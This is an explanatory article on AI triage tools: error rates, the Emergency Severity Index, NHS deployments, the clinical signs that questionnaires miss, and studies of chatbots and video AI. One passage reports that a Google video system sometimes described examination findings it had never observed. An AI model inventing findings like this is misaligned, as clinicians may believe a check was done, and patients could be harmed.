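# AI triage tools, the clinical signs they miss, and clinicians' power to override them

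## What does a triage tool do, and what information does it receive?

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, telephone advice lines triage callers by questioning them, and in general practices a receptionist decides which requests a doctor should see first. A triage tool is any software that recommends an urgency level or a place of care. Some tools run on fixed rules that clinicians wrote. Others use machine learning, deriving their own rules from large numbers of past cases or texts. Both kinds work mostly from words and numbers that somebody has entered, whereas a nurse in the same room as the patient can also look, listen and touch. Much of the argument about these tools concerns that difference, and whether clinicians who disagree with a recommendation should be free to override it with their own judgement.

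Acuity is the urgency of a patient's condition, which clinicians usually grade on a scale of four or five levels. A disposition is the recommended next step rather than a diagnosis, and it may be self-care, a pharmacy, a routine appointment, the emergency department or an ambulance. Triage at first contact with the UK's National Health Service (NHS) is often less about naming a disease than working out what the patient is asking for and where to send them, as Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation in the NHS*.

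### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference judgement or the outcome warrants. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than that. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, describe the harm on each side: an under-triaged patient may get worse for want of care, while an over-triaged one takes up scarce resources and may undergo tests or treatments that carry risks of their own. The two rates are fractions:

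- under-triage rate = emergencies that the tool rates as less urgent ÷ all emergencies
- over-triage rate = non-emergencies that the tool rates as emergencies ÷ all non-emergencies

Suppose that 1,000 people use a tool and that 100 of them have an emergency. The figures are invented.

| | Tool recommends emergency care | Tool recommends something less urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 80 | 20 | 100 |
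| Not an emergency | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The under-triage rate is 20/100, or 20%, and the over-triage rate is 90/900, or 10%. Although the over-triage rate is lower, more than half of the 170 people whom the tool sends to emergency care do not need it, because non-emergencies are much more common. Several of the telephone studies that Nguyen and colleagues review divide by all patients instead, which would give the same tool an under-triage rate of only 2% (20 of 1,000). That figure does not show that the tool misses one emergency in five.

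Developers can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. If they lower the threshold for recommending emergency care, the tool might miss 10 emergencies instead of 20 but send 270 non-emergencies to hospital instead of 90. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for companies that sell digital triage, argue that remote tools should lean towards caution because they lack a physical examination and non-verbal cues. NHS 111, England's urgent-advice service, may already do this. Shaw and colleagues note that its algorithms can over-triage as a precaution when information is limited.

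Both rates also depend on how researchers determine the right answer. They have used second reviews of the case, patient surveys, malpractice claims and autopsies, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that studies using different methods report markedly different error rates.

### Four kinds of tool and one patient

An invented patient illustrates what each kind of tool receives. He is 74 and has been short of breath since the morning. His face is greyish, and he stops for air between phrases. When his daughter asks what is wrong, he says he is "just tired". A nurse who measured his vital signs would find a heart rate of 108 beats a minute, a breathing rate of 24 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 91%. Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, which a finger clip can estimate.

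A **branching symptom checker** shows a member of the public a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. NHS 111 online is an example. According to NHS England's *NHS 111 online*, users enter their age, sex and postcode, choose the symptom that bothers them most that day, and answer questions about it. The NHS offers about 120 topics, limits the service to people aged five and over, and lets one person answer on behalf of another. It also tells users that a longer series of questions usually means a less serious problem.

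The tired man's record begins with the facts that he is 74 and male, his postcode, and whichever topic comes closest to tiredness. If a question about his breathing follows, the tool receives the option he taps, and he may well tap the mild one if he believes he is only tired. The tool receives information about his colour only if a question about it comes up and he or his daughter has noticed it.

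A triage chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Many people use a general-purpose chatbot for triage, describing a symptom and asking whether it needs a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to its chatbot, though these include requests to explain a laboratory result or prepare for an appointment.

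The chatbot works from what the user types. Since July 2026, users in the United States have also been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health, which stores health readings on an iPhone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the records come through b.well, a health-data network, and users can also connect wellness apps such as Function and MyFitnessPal. Each connection requires the user's explicit permission. The tired man types that he has been tired lately and wonders whether to bother the doctor. Unless he has connected his data, the chatbot has only that sentence until he adds more. With connected data, it might also have a list of his medicines or a pulse reading from a watch.

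With a telephone script, the software supplies the questions and a person reads them out. England's script is NHS Pathways, which dates from 2005. All of NHS 111 and half of the country's ambulance services use it (NHS England, *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*), and it handles more than 15 million calls a year (Royal College of General Practitioners, *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*). The caller speaks to a Health Advisor, who has special training but is not a clinician and works within the script. Clinicians can advise the Health Advisor or take over the call.

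NHS England's *How it works* describes a fixed order for each call. Module 0 rules out some but not all life-threatening conditions. Module 1 then opens with a body map that matches the patient's age and gender. The Health Advisor picks a pathway for the body area or system based on the main or worst symptom the caller reports. If no single symptom stands out, the Health Advisor should seek clinical advice. Otherwise, each answer determines the next question until the call reaches a disposition, ends early or passes to a clinician.

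The tool receives the patient's age, gender, main symptom, where it is in the body, and the answers to the questions. Sometimes it also receives a measurement that the caller can take at home. NHS England's *NHS Pathways designing with clinical equity* describes a rule that callers with COVID-19 should be sent an emergency ambulance if their oxygen saturation is 92% or less. Under that rule, a man whose cheap finger clip showed 91% would have qualified for an ambulance.

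Without one, he tells the Health Advisor that he is tired. She can also hear him pause for breath in mid-sentence, which a typed form would not show. The software receives this information only if she uses it to answer one of its questions.

**The emergency-department model.** Once a patient reaches hospital, a nurse can measure him, and a statistical model can use the measurements. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Discharge*, survey 46 papers on language-processing tools for emergency departments and put the task into one formula:

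ŷ = argmax p(y | x), where y is one of the acuity levels

The model estimates the probability of each triage level from the input and recommends the most probable one. The simplest input is the chief complaint (a short free-text reason for the visit) and the vital signs, such as heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Other designs add demographic details, the dialogue so far, passages retrieved from the medical literature, or information from the patient's electronic record.

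For the tired man, x now contains the word "tired", his age (74), his sex, his vital signs (108, 24 and 91), and perhaps an old heart attack from his records. Of the four tools, only this one routinely receives vital signs. It still doesn't receive the greyish colour of his face unless the nurse types it in.

Srirag and colleagues warn that researchers typically evaluate these models on notes or records completed later in the visit, so the input x contains information that no triage nurse would have had when the patient arrived. Only five of the 46 papers they reviewed deal with triage, and none of the 46 reports use in a working emergency department. These counts cover published language-processing research, not the products that hospitals have bought.

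### The Emergency Severity Index

Much of this research uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), an acuity scale that two American emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed in the late 1990s. The scale has five levels, and level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it.

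| Level | What the triage nurse concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient needs a lifesaving intervention immediately | A patient who has stopped breathing |
| 2 | The situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or lethargic, or has severe pain or distress | Signs of a stroke; chest pain that may be a heart attack |
| 3 | The patient is stable and will need two or more types of resource | Blood tests and a CT scan |
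| 4 | The patient is stable and will need one type of resource | Stitches for a simple cut |
| 5 | The patient is stable and will need no such resource | A repeat prescription |

The nurse assigns the level through four decision points, in order. At point A the nurse identifies level 1 patients, and at point B level 2 patients. At point C the nurse predicts how many types of resource each remaining patient will use. Three different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Oral medicines, crutches and a tetanus injection don't count as resources. At point D the nurse checks the vital signs. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse should consider moving the patient to a more urgent level.

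The tired man's case shows how the points work together. He is awake and talking, so he probably does not meet the test at point A. At point B, a nurse who looks at him should stop and assign level 2, because the Emergency Nurses Association lists increasing respiratory effort among its high-risk situations and warns that a cardiac event may appear as fatigue, nausea or weakness instead of chest pain. If the nurse instead takes him at his word and moves on to point C, blood tests and a chest X-ray count as two resources, so he becomes level 3. All three of his vital signs then cross the thresholds at point D, which gives the nurse a second chance to catch the mistake.

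The association tells nurses that a patient's appearance, work of breathing, pulses and skin may be enough to recognise that the patient needs immediate lifesaving help. It also says that taking a full set of vital signs should not delay care when a patient is visibly deteriorating.

ESI levels 1 and 2 reflect danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 reflect expected workload, so a model trained to reproduce ESI levels learns a mix of the two. Rating a level 2 patient as level 3 can leave a sick person in the waiting room, whereas rating a level 4 patient as level 5 mostly misjudges whether someone needs treatment such as stitches. Srirag and colleagues observe that most studies nevertheless treat the levels as unordered categories. A plain accuracy score then counts both errors equally. The ESI also sets no maximum waiting time, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales,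 so a level 2 rating carries no deadline by itself.

### Triage tools in the NHS in 2026

Alongside NHS Pathways, English general practices have begun to use products that their makers advertise as AI. Shaw and colleagues name Klinik, Visiba and Patchs AI, and say it is hard to judge how robust or consistent such tools are beyond what the advertising claims. They describe AI-enabled triage as software that combines machine learning with rule-based clinical logic and draws on the patient's request, the medical record and the service's capacity.

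Unlike the other two inputs, capacity carries no information about how ill a patient is. The Emergency Nurses Association insists that an ESI level should reflect the patient's current risk, not how crowded the department is. A general-practice tool can follow the same principle if capacity affects only where and when it sends a patient, but not if a full appointment book lowers the urgency rating.

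A patient's medical record could help a triage tool distinguish between people who report the same symptom. Two people who both type "tired" may need very different responses if one has a record of heart disease. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at the University of Oxford, says the patient's history is not usually part of triage currently when someone phones a general practice. Her project, Intelligent Navigation, combines a short text chat in the NHS App with a clinical summary that the software assembles from the patient's records. The University of Oxford says the project has £709,630 in public funding and that Visiba is its industrial partner.

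The largest planned deployment is also in the NHS App. NHS England announced in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* (July 2026) that an AI triage tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It either directs the patient to a service, which may be a pharmacy or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians. The first route is hard to reconcile with Shaw and colleagues' statement that final decisions in AI-enabled triage remain, for now, subject to human review.

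NHS England based the expansion on a trial at one practice in Sussex, where the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, a report in a magazine for general practitioners, adds that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool or whether the demand had moved online. The fall in phone queuing also does not show whether the tool under-triaged patients.

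DECIDE (Digitally Enabled Care in Diverse Environments), a publicly funded research centre run by the University of Oxford with the research institute RAND Europe, is conducting an independent evaluation of AI-supported triage. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* describes a study of triage at the point of first contact, chiefly in general practice, that aims to find out what works, for whom and in what setting. The protocol by Shaw and colleagues includes a literature review, a survey of suppliers, interviews with patients and staff, and observation of practice staff handling requests. Workshop participants will then try to agree on what good practice would look like and how to reach it. The team also plans a framework that local services could use to monitor their own tools, and it expects to finish by the end of January 2027. This formative evaluation aims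 to improve how the tools are used while the NHS is still introducing them, so it will probably show more about how practices work with the tools than about how many emergencies the tools miss.

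## Which signs does a clinician notice that the tool never receives?

The tired man's grey face and broken sentences are subtle signs, meaning clues to serious illness that are hard to put into words or enter on a form. A clinician can notice many of them within seconds of meeting a patient, before anyone asks a question. Typed answers convey few of them, for reasons that differ from sign to sign.

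### A catalogue of subtle signs

The table groups the main signs by the sense that detects them or the person who reports them. The illnesses are examples from ordinary clinical teaching, and each sign can point to more than one of them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and shock is a failure of the circulation to supply the organs.

| Source | Sign | What it can point to | Why a questionnaire loses it |
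|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Grey, bluish or mottled skin | Shock, sepsis, low oxygen | Patients rarely see their own colour, and it looks different on different skins |
| Sight | Skin pulling in between the ribs, flaring nostrils | Pneumonia, asthma, a chest infection in a baby | "Short of breath" covers everything from mild to dangerous |
| Sight | New unsteadiness, or inability to walk | Stroke, severe infection | The person is usually sitting down while answering |
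| Sight | A limp child who barely responds | Sepsis, meningitis | A parent may choose "sleepy" |
| Sound | A weak, moaning or high-pitched cry | Meningitis, other serious infection | The form records only that the baby is crying |
| Sound | Stopping for breath in mid-sentence | Severe asthma, heart failure | Typed text has no pauses |
| Sound | Slurred speech | Stroke, low blood sugar | Typing hides it, and the speaker may not notice |
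| Touch | Cold, clammy skin; a rigid abdomen | Shock; infection or bleeding inside the abdomen | It takes a trained hand |
| Smell | Sweet, fruity breath | A dangerous complication of diabetes | Few people would think to report it |
| Change from usual | Newly quiet, muddled or off food | Infection, stroke, a drug side effect | The form has nothing to compare today with |
| Another person's worry | "This isn't like him" | Almost any serious illness | Worry isn't on the list of symptoms |

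A questionnaire can ask about many of these signs, but the answer is a layperson's judgement, reduced to the closest option. A parent might tick "breathing fast" for a feverish toddler or for one whose ribs show with every breath. The form records the same answer for both children, although a nurse would see the difference at a glance.

A clinician on the telephone can hear a patient but can't see, touch or smell them, and when the patient fills in a form in an app instead, the sound is lost too.

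A change from a patient's usual state is harder still for a tool to detect, because no single observation shows it. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, reviewed 12 studies in which general practitioners (GPs) described what first made them uneasy. One doctor described patients who walk in with "a magnolia colour" that isn't simple anaemia, and said "you just have to know the patient". Others noticed that a patient sat or spoke differently, or had started to come more often. Software with access to the medical record could count the visits, but records seldom describe how a person normally looks, sits or talks.

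### How much a first glance conveys

In *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations*, Tschoellitsch, Krummenacker and colleagues (2023) studied 1,506 adults at an Austrian emergency department. After each patient entered the triage room and before history-taking began, a final-year medical student noted 18 things, such as how the patient got in, posture, facial expression, colour, breathing, clothes and hygiene, including any smell. The researchers then trained statistical models on these notes.

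The models predicted hospital admission with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For urgent need of attention, the AUROC was 0.73, and the model identified only 53% of the urgent patients. The reference for urgency was the triage nurse's rating, and the nurse had also seen the patient, so some of the agreement may arise because two people saw the same face.

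Age was the strongest predictor, followed by the ability to walk. Arriving by ambulance, lying on a stretcher, breathing pattern and bringing a suitcase, presumably because the patient expected to stay, were also predictors. Hospital software often already receives some of this information. The American model in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* uses age, sex, mode of arrival, five vital signs, the chief complaint and active medical problems. It has no input for gait, effort of breathing or whether the patient brought a suitcase.

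Grey skin was not among the strongest predictors, but only seven of the 1,506 patients had it. That is too few to affect a statistical ranking much, however important the sign was for those seven. The department also sent its most critical arrivals straight to a resuscitation bay, so the student never recorded them.

### Gut feeling about children

Clinicians often report what they see and hear as a gut feeling that something is wrong. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covers 3,890 children and young people who came to primary care in Flanders, Belgium. Doctors recorded both their clinical assessment and their intuitive response. They judged 3,369 of the children not to be severely ill, and six of those later went into hospital with a serious infection.

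The doctors had felt uneasy about two of the six. They had also felt uneasy about 44 of the 3,363 who had no serious infection. The likelihood ratio compares the two rates:

(2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,363) ≈ 25.5

A gut feeling was about 25 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the others, though that ratio rests on only six cases and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Serious infection was so rare that the feeling raised the chance of it only from 0.2% to about 4% (2 of 46). Acting on every such feeling could have caught two of the six missed cases, but it would also have raised 44 false alarms, about one for every 77 children in the group. According to the University of Oxford, less experienced doctors had the feeling more often, but experience did not make it more accurate.

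*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* found that the signs most closely associated with the feeling were drowsiness, not laughing, abnormal breathing, weight loss and convulsions. Outside the examination, the strongest factor was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones, with an odds ratio of 36.3. That ratio measures how strongly the parent's concern was associated with the doctor's gut feeling, not how often worried parents were right.

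Results from an emergency department were much weaker. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* covers 162 feverish children, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. It reports a likelihood ratio of 3.1 for gut feeling but describes gut feeling alone as not significantly predictive. The confidence interval, 1.9 to 5.1, excludes 1, the value that would make gut feeling uninformative, so it seems fairer to call it a weak signal than no signal. The ratio for parental concern was only 1.4. A clinician's sense of reassurance was more useful, for ruling out infection. The setting may explain part of the contrast with Flanders, since more than a quarter of these children were seriously infected and most parents who have brought a feverish child to hospital are probably already worried.

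*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* examines what the feeling consists of. In 8,394 English children with a cough, it was associated with pallor, fast breathing, skin pulling in around the ribs, crackles in the chest, and a parent's report of low energy, all things a clinician could name. Once the analysis allowed for such factors, the feeling had no remaining association with reconsultation. Much of it was probably a quick sum of ordinary signs, but somebody still has to see the ribs and hear the crackles before anyone can enter them in the questionnaire.

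A clinician's gut feeling can also be used as an input. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that largely rules out serious infection when a child has none of four features: clinician gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea at age 1 to 2.5 years. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. A tool could apply it only after a clinician had met the child.

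### Gut feeling about cancer

Cancer develops more slowly than sepsis, but there is more evidence on GPs' intuition about it. Friedemann Smith and colleagues pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). In one Norwegian cohort, 58 of the 1,515 patients who aroused suspicion had cancer (3.8%), compared with 24 of the 3,854 others (0.6%).

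Some of that gap may come from testing, because a doctor who orders more tests will find more cancers before a study closes. The Norwegian doctors investigated 89.5% of the patients they felt uneasy about and 30.6% of the rest. Many of the feelings also began with a symptom that a questionnaire can ask about, most often unintentional weight loss. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* covered 155 Spanish GPs and 1,487 patients. The doctors felt alarm in 22% of consultations, but the alarm had a sensitivity of only 59% for cancer at two months, which means it missed about four in ten cases.

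GPs' gut feelings rarely leave a usable record. Some GPs omit them from referral letters because specialists have turned down referrals based on them. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues note in *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* (2021) that a gut feeling does not count as a legitimate reason for a cancer referral. A model trained on medical records can't learn what the magnolia colour meant if no doctor wrote it down.

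### Nurses' worry

Hospital nurses have done more than GPs to turn unease into something they can record. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of research on general wards, sorted 37 signs and symptoms into ten groups. Nurses often described having felt worried before the vital signs changed. But all the evidence was retrospective, and people who know that a patient collapsed may remember more worry than they felt.

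Dutch researchers built a checklist from such signs, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS). Its nine indicators are breathing, circulation, rigors (violent shivering), mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's own feelings, and the nurse's subjective observations. Several of these overlap with vital signs, but agitation and an unexpected course do not. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on a related scale, gives the example of a patient having a heart attack, who needs emergency care but may score below 5 on the National Early Warning Score, a British scale based on vital signs.

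In later studies, nurses recorded their worry as it arose. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in the United States rate each patient's potential for deterioration on a five-point scale at the start of the shift and whenever it changed. Across 31,159 patient-shifts and 169 outcome events, they concluded that worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* also found that a worry checklist could still help identify patients with complications on surgical wards where patients already wore sensors. A common reason for the worry was that the patient reported feeling worse.

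Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Nurses Worry* that hospitals use nurses' worry as a reason to escalate care, although its meaning is not always clear. Ward nurses have hours or days to learn how a patient normally behaves, but a triage nurse has minutes, so the ward results may overstate what worry can add at triage.

### Patients who lose the most

For many patients, missing a visual sign does limited harm. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, a study of a Google system, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that questions can often make up for a missed visual sign. This depends on the patient being able and willing to describe what is wrong.

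In an infant, colour, tone, breathing and cry are most of the evidence, and a form receives them only through a parent who may never have seen a seriously ill baby. Someone on the telephone can at least hear the cry. A form can also miss signs in older children. GPs in the cancer review mentioned irritability, bad moods and lack of enthusiasm as warning cues, all of which a parent could reasonably put down to a cold.

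People with dementia may show pain as agitation, or an infection as sleepiness. New confusion is enough for level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index, but a stranger can't tell whether confusion is new without help from someone who knows the person. A stranger needs the same help when a patient with a learning disability shows pain only through a change in habits, which a regular carer may spot immediately. If the form has questions about symptoms but none about behaviour, the carer has nowhere to record that change.

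Patients who minimise their symptoms, like the tired man, can speak, but what they say is misleading. A nurse can compare the man's words with his face, whereas software that receives only the words has nothing to check them against. In the opinion column *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) objects to software that measures patients' need by their ability to describe illness in terms the system recognises. His example is a woman who says only that she is "just off".

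### Can cameras and microphones supply the missing signs?

If a triage tool misses signs because it receives no images or sound, developers can add a camera and a microphone. Researchers have tried this with patients in emergency departments and with actors in video consultations.

For *Hospitalization prediction from the emergency department using computer vision AI* (2024), Ip, Xenochristou and colleagues used a mobile phone to film adult emergency patients performing simple tasks. A model that used only the video predicted admission with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.678 for a model that used the usual triage data. A model that used both reached only 0.714, which suggests that much of what the video captured was already in the triage data.

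*Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Taiwan, focused on breathing. The researchers filmed the masked lower face, neck and clothed chest of 118 adults for 30 seconds each, and software converted their chest movements into a curve. The model also used an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) for the 33 patients who had one.

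| Input to the Taiwanese models | AUROC for admission |
|---|---|
| Triage level, age, sex, heart rate and breathing rate | 0.730 |
| Breathing video alone | 0.810 |
| Breathing video, plus electrocardiogram where available | 0.863 |
| All of these together | 0.893 |

The gain over ordinary triage data is much larger than in the American study, but it is based on 32 admissions at one hospital. In a later group of 20 patients there, the video and electrocardiogram model scored 0.780, with a confidence interval from 0.562 to 0.970. The team excluded patients who needed immediate resuscitation and those whose severe psychiatric disorder impeded communication. Nobody in the study was at the most urgent triage level and only six were at the second, so it provides little evidence about finding emergencies. Admission is also an imperfect measure of urgency, because someone with a severe allergic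 reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day. The software keeps only the breathing curve, so it would discard the tired man's colour even with the camera pointed at him.

Microphones have mostly been used for purposes other than detecting vocal cues. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of six studies, includes a voice-based medical input system that helps staff with documentation. A transcript of the tired man's speech would contain the word "tired" but not his pauses. Even a system that detects a vocal cue may not act on it. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which voice systems identified distress when asked about it but often did not use it when making decisions.

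Google's video systems come closest to working like a clinician, since they can talk to patients and guide them through an examination. In Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, ten hospital doctors in training played the patients in 120 video consultations covering 20 scenarios. On checklists specific to each case, experienced physicians scored 73% for physical examination and Google's AI co-clinician scored 51%. For detecting red flags, the symptoms that demand urgent action, the scores were 87% and 67%. Both scored about 92% on triage.

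Some of the system's errors were almost comic, such as telling one patient to "follow my finger". More seriously, it sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently inferring them from how the case seemed to be developing. An invented finding is arguably worse than a missing one, because a nurse who reads it may believe that somebody has checked.

Three months later, Nagda and colleagues reported on another Google system, AMIE (Video). One part of it talks to the patient and a second plans the consultation. A third processes the video and audio and keeps a running list of its observations, so a cough in the first minute is still available in the ninth. Across 100 scenarios with professional actors, AMIE scored 74% for perception and examination, against 47% for ten primary care physicians. The scenarios, checklists and doctors differed from those in the May study,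 so this result does not necessarily reverse that one. The physicians also tended to ask questions instead of having patients perform movements on camera, so they may have lost marks because they didn't examine patients, rather than because they missed visible signs.

In separate automated tests of what AMIE could perceive, it scored 3% on nystagmus (a flickering of the eyes that can accompany a stroke), 24% on tremor, and 29% on emotional state and expressiveness.

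The use of actors limits both studies. An actor can pant, limp or wince, but cannot turn grey or lower his oxygen saturation to 91%. Nagda and colleagues restricted their scenarios to illnesses that people can act, and left out children and skin conditions. They say that studying older patients with several illnesses, or with sensory or cognitive impairments, is an essential next step, and that the system is not ready for clinical use.

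They also compared AMIE with a text-only version of itself. Video improved the examination scores, but diagnostic accuracy was about the same. Nagda and colleagues suggest that seeing the patient may matter most when the patient's words and appearance conflict, but they did not design the scenarios around such conflicts. Cases like the tired man's, which involve this kind of conflict, remain largely untested.

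Better cameras will not capture touch or smell. Nobody can feel for a rigid abdomen over a video link, although a patient can press where told and report what hurts. Recording a patient's baseline is more feasible, provided the camera runs for long enough. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement*, a study protocol with no results yet, describes a plan to film intensive-care patients around the clock, generally for at least 72 hours, to measure delirium, a state of acute confusion. A camera at a triage desk would have only the few minutes that a nurse usually spends with a patient she has never met.

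## Why do patients' accounts reach the tool incomplete?

Some signs are hard to put into words. But patients also leave out facts they could easily state, because they don't realise those facts matter. Elicitation means getting a patient to say what matters. A doctor who heard the tired man say "just tired" might ask whether he could still climb his own stairs and whether he had slept lying flat. He knows both answers but hasn't mentioned them, because neither seems to him to have much to do with being tired.

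One more detail from a patient can change which advice is right. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that give the public triage advice, gives the example of a person who types only that they feel dizzy. If they then report weakness on one side of the body, they need emergency care. If they skipped a meal, recovered quickly and have no warning signs, brief self-care advice might be enough.

The exchange can fail because the patient omits something, the tool doesn't ask, the tool misreads the answer, or the patient doesn't follow the advice. A randomised study at the University of Oxford offers evidence on all four.

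### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for a study of large language models (LLMs), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, added irrelevant details, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions a sensible person might consider.

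Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. Control participants used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Everyone then chose a disposition and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

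| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model | – |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose dispositions about as well as the people with chatbots did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

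The middle row averages about 69%. That is roughly 26 percentage points lower than with the full scenario, and the participants' final answers were at least another 34 points lower, so more was lost on the way back to the participant than on the way to the model. Missing information doesn't fully explain the first drop, since the researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while participants could ask whatever they liked.

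The disposition column matters more for triage, and the gap there is smaller, mainly because the models' scores were not high to begin with. Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong level of care more than two times in five, and better elicitation would not have fixed those errors.

The three models are old, as Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using those models would do better too.

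### What patients leave out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question, which leaves nine in which the participant added nothing. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, though all three point towards gallstones.

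Thirty conversations are too few for a reliable rate, and it is hard to guess whether the figure is too high or too low for real patients. The participants read their symptoms in a written scenario, whereas real patients must first notice theirs. But a real patient in pain has a stronger reason to describe it than a volunteer earning £2.25. Andrew Bean's explanation, in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), is that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model".

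In the study's best-known example, two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because very similar messages received opposite advice, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. That is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so the model had a reason to treat the message as more urgent. The worse failure was in the other conversation. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the participant wrote that their neck was too stiff to look down, and GPT-4o replied that it could be a migraine or tension headache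 and advised rest. A doctor would want to know how the pain began before offering that reassurance, and a stiff neck with pain from light is worrying even if the onset is unknown.

People may also write less when they expect a machine to read it. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment that Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues published in *Nature Health*. They asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports meant for a doctor averaged 255.6 characters, and those meant for a chatbot averaged 228.7. The chatbot reports were also less suitable for judging urgency, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

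A difference of 27 characters, or about a tenth, is small but could include an important detail, since "and it came on suddenly" takes only 23. It is unclear whether the shorter accounts left out details like this, because length is a crude measure of content and the university gives no figure for the drop in suitability.

The reports were simulated, so the writers' treatment didn't depend on what they wrote. The experiment also compared written messages rather than conversations. A real doctor would have asked follow-up questions, which might have widened the gap, but a good chatbot might have asked them too, which would have narrowed it. Kunde suggests that many people expect software to match them to a standard pattern and ignore their particular circumstances; distrust of algorithms and worries about privacy may also contribute. These explanations are plausible, but the university presents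 them as likely reasons rather than results. It suggests showing users an example of a good description and having the software ask for missing details.

### Questions the tool doesn't ask

A branching symptom checker asks only the questions on its list. A chatbot can ask any question, but it can also answer without asking one first.

Most tests of medical chatbots don't examine incomplete accounts, because someone has already selected the important facts for each test case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such a case and a patient's first unsorted worry the "preformulation gap". It argues that a chatbot can under-triage or falsely reassure a patient before anyone has worked out what the problem is, and that a high score on tidy cases doesn't measure performance at that stage. The paper proposes checking whether a model asks the key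 questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, and leaves a usable summary for whoever takes over.

Users can make matters worse by asking closed questions. Several of the Oxford participants asked the model such questions, for example whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A doctor would probably set that question aside and start again from the symptoms. If a chatbot simply answers it, the patient has chosen which diagnosis to discuss.

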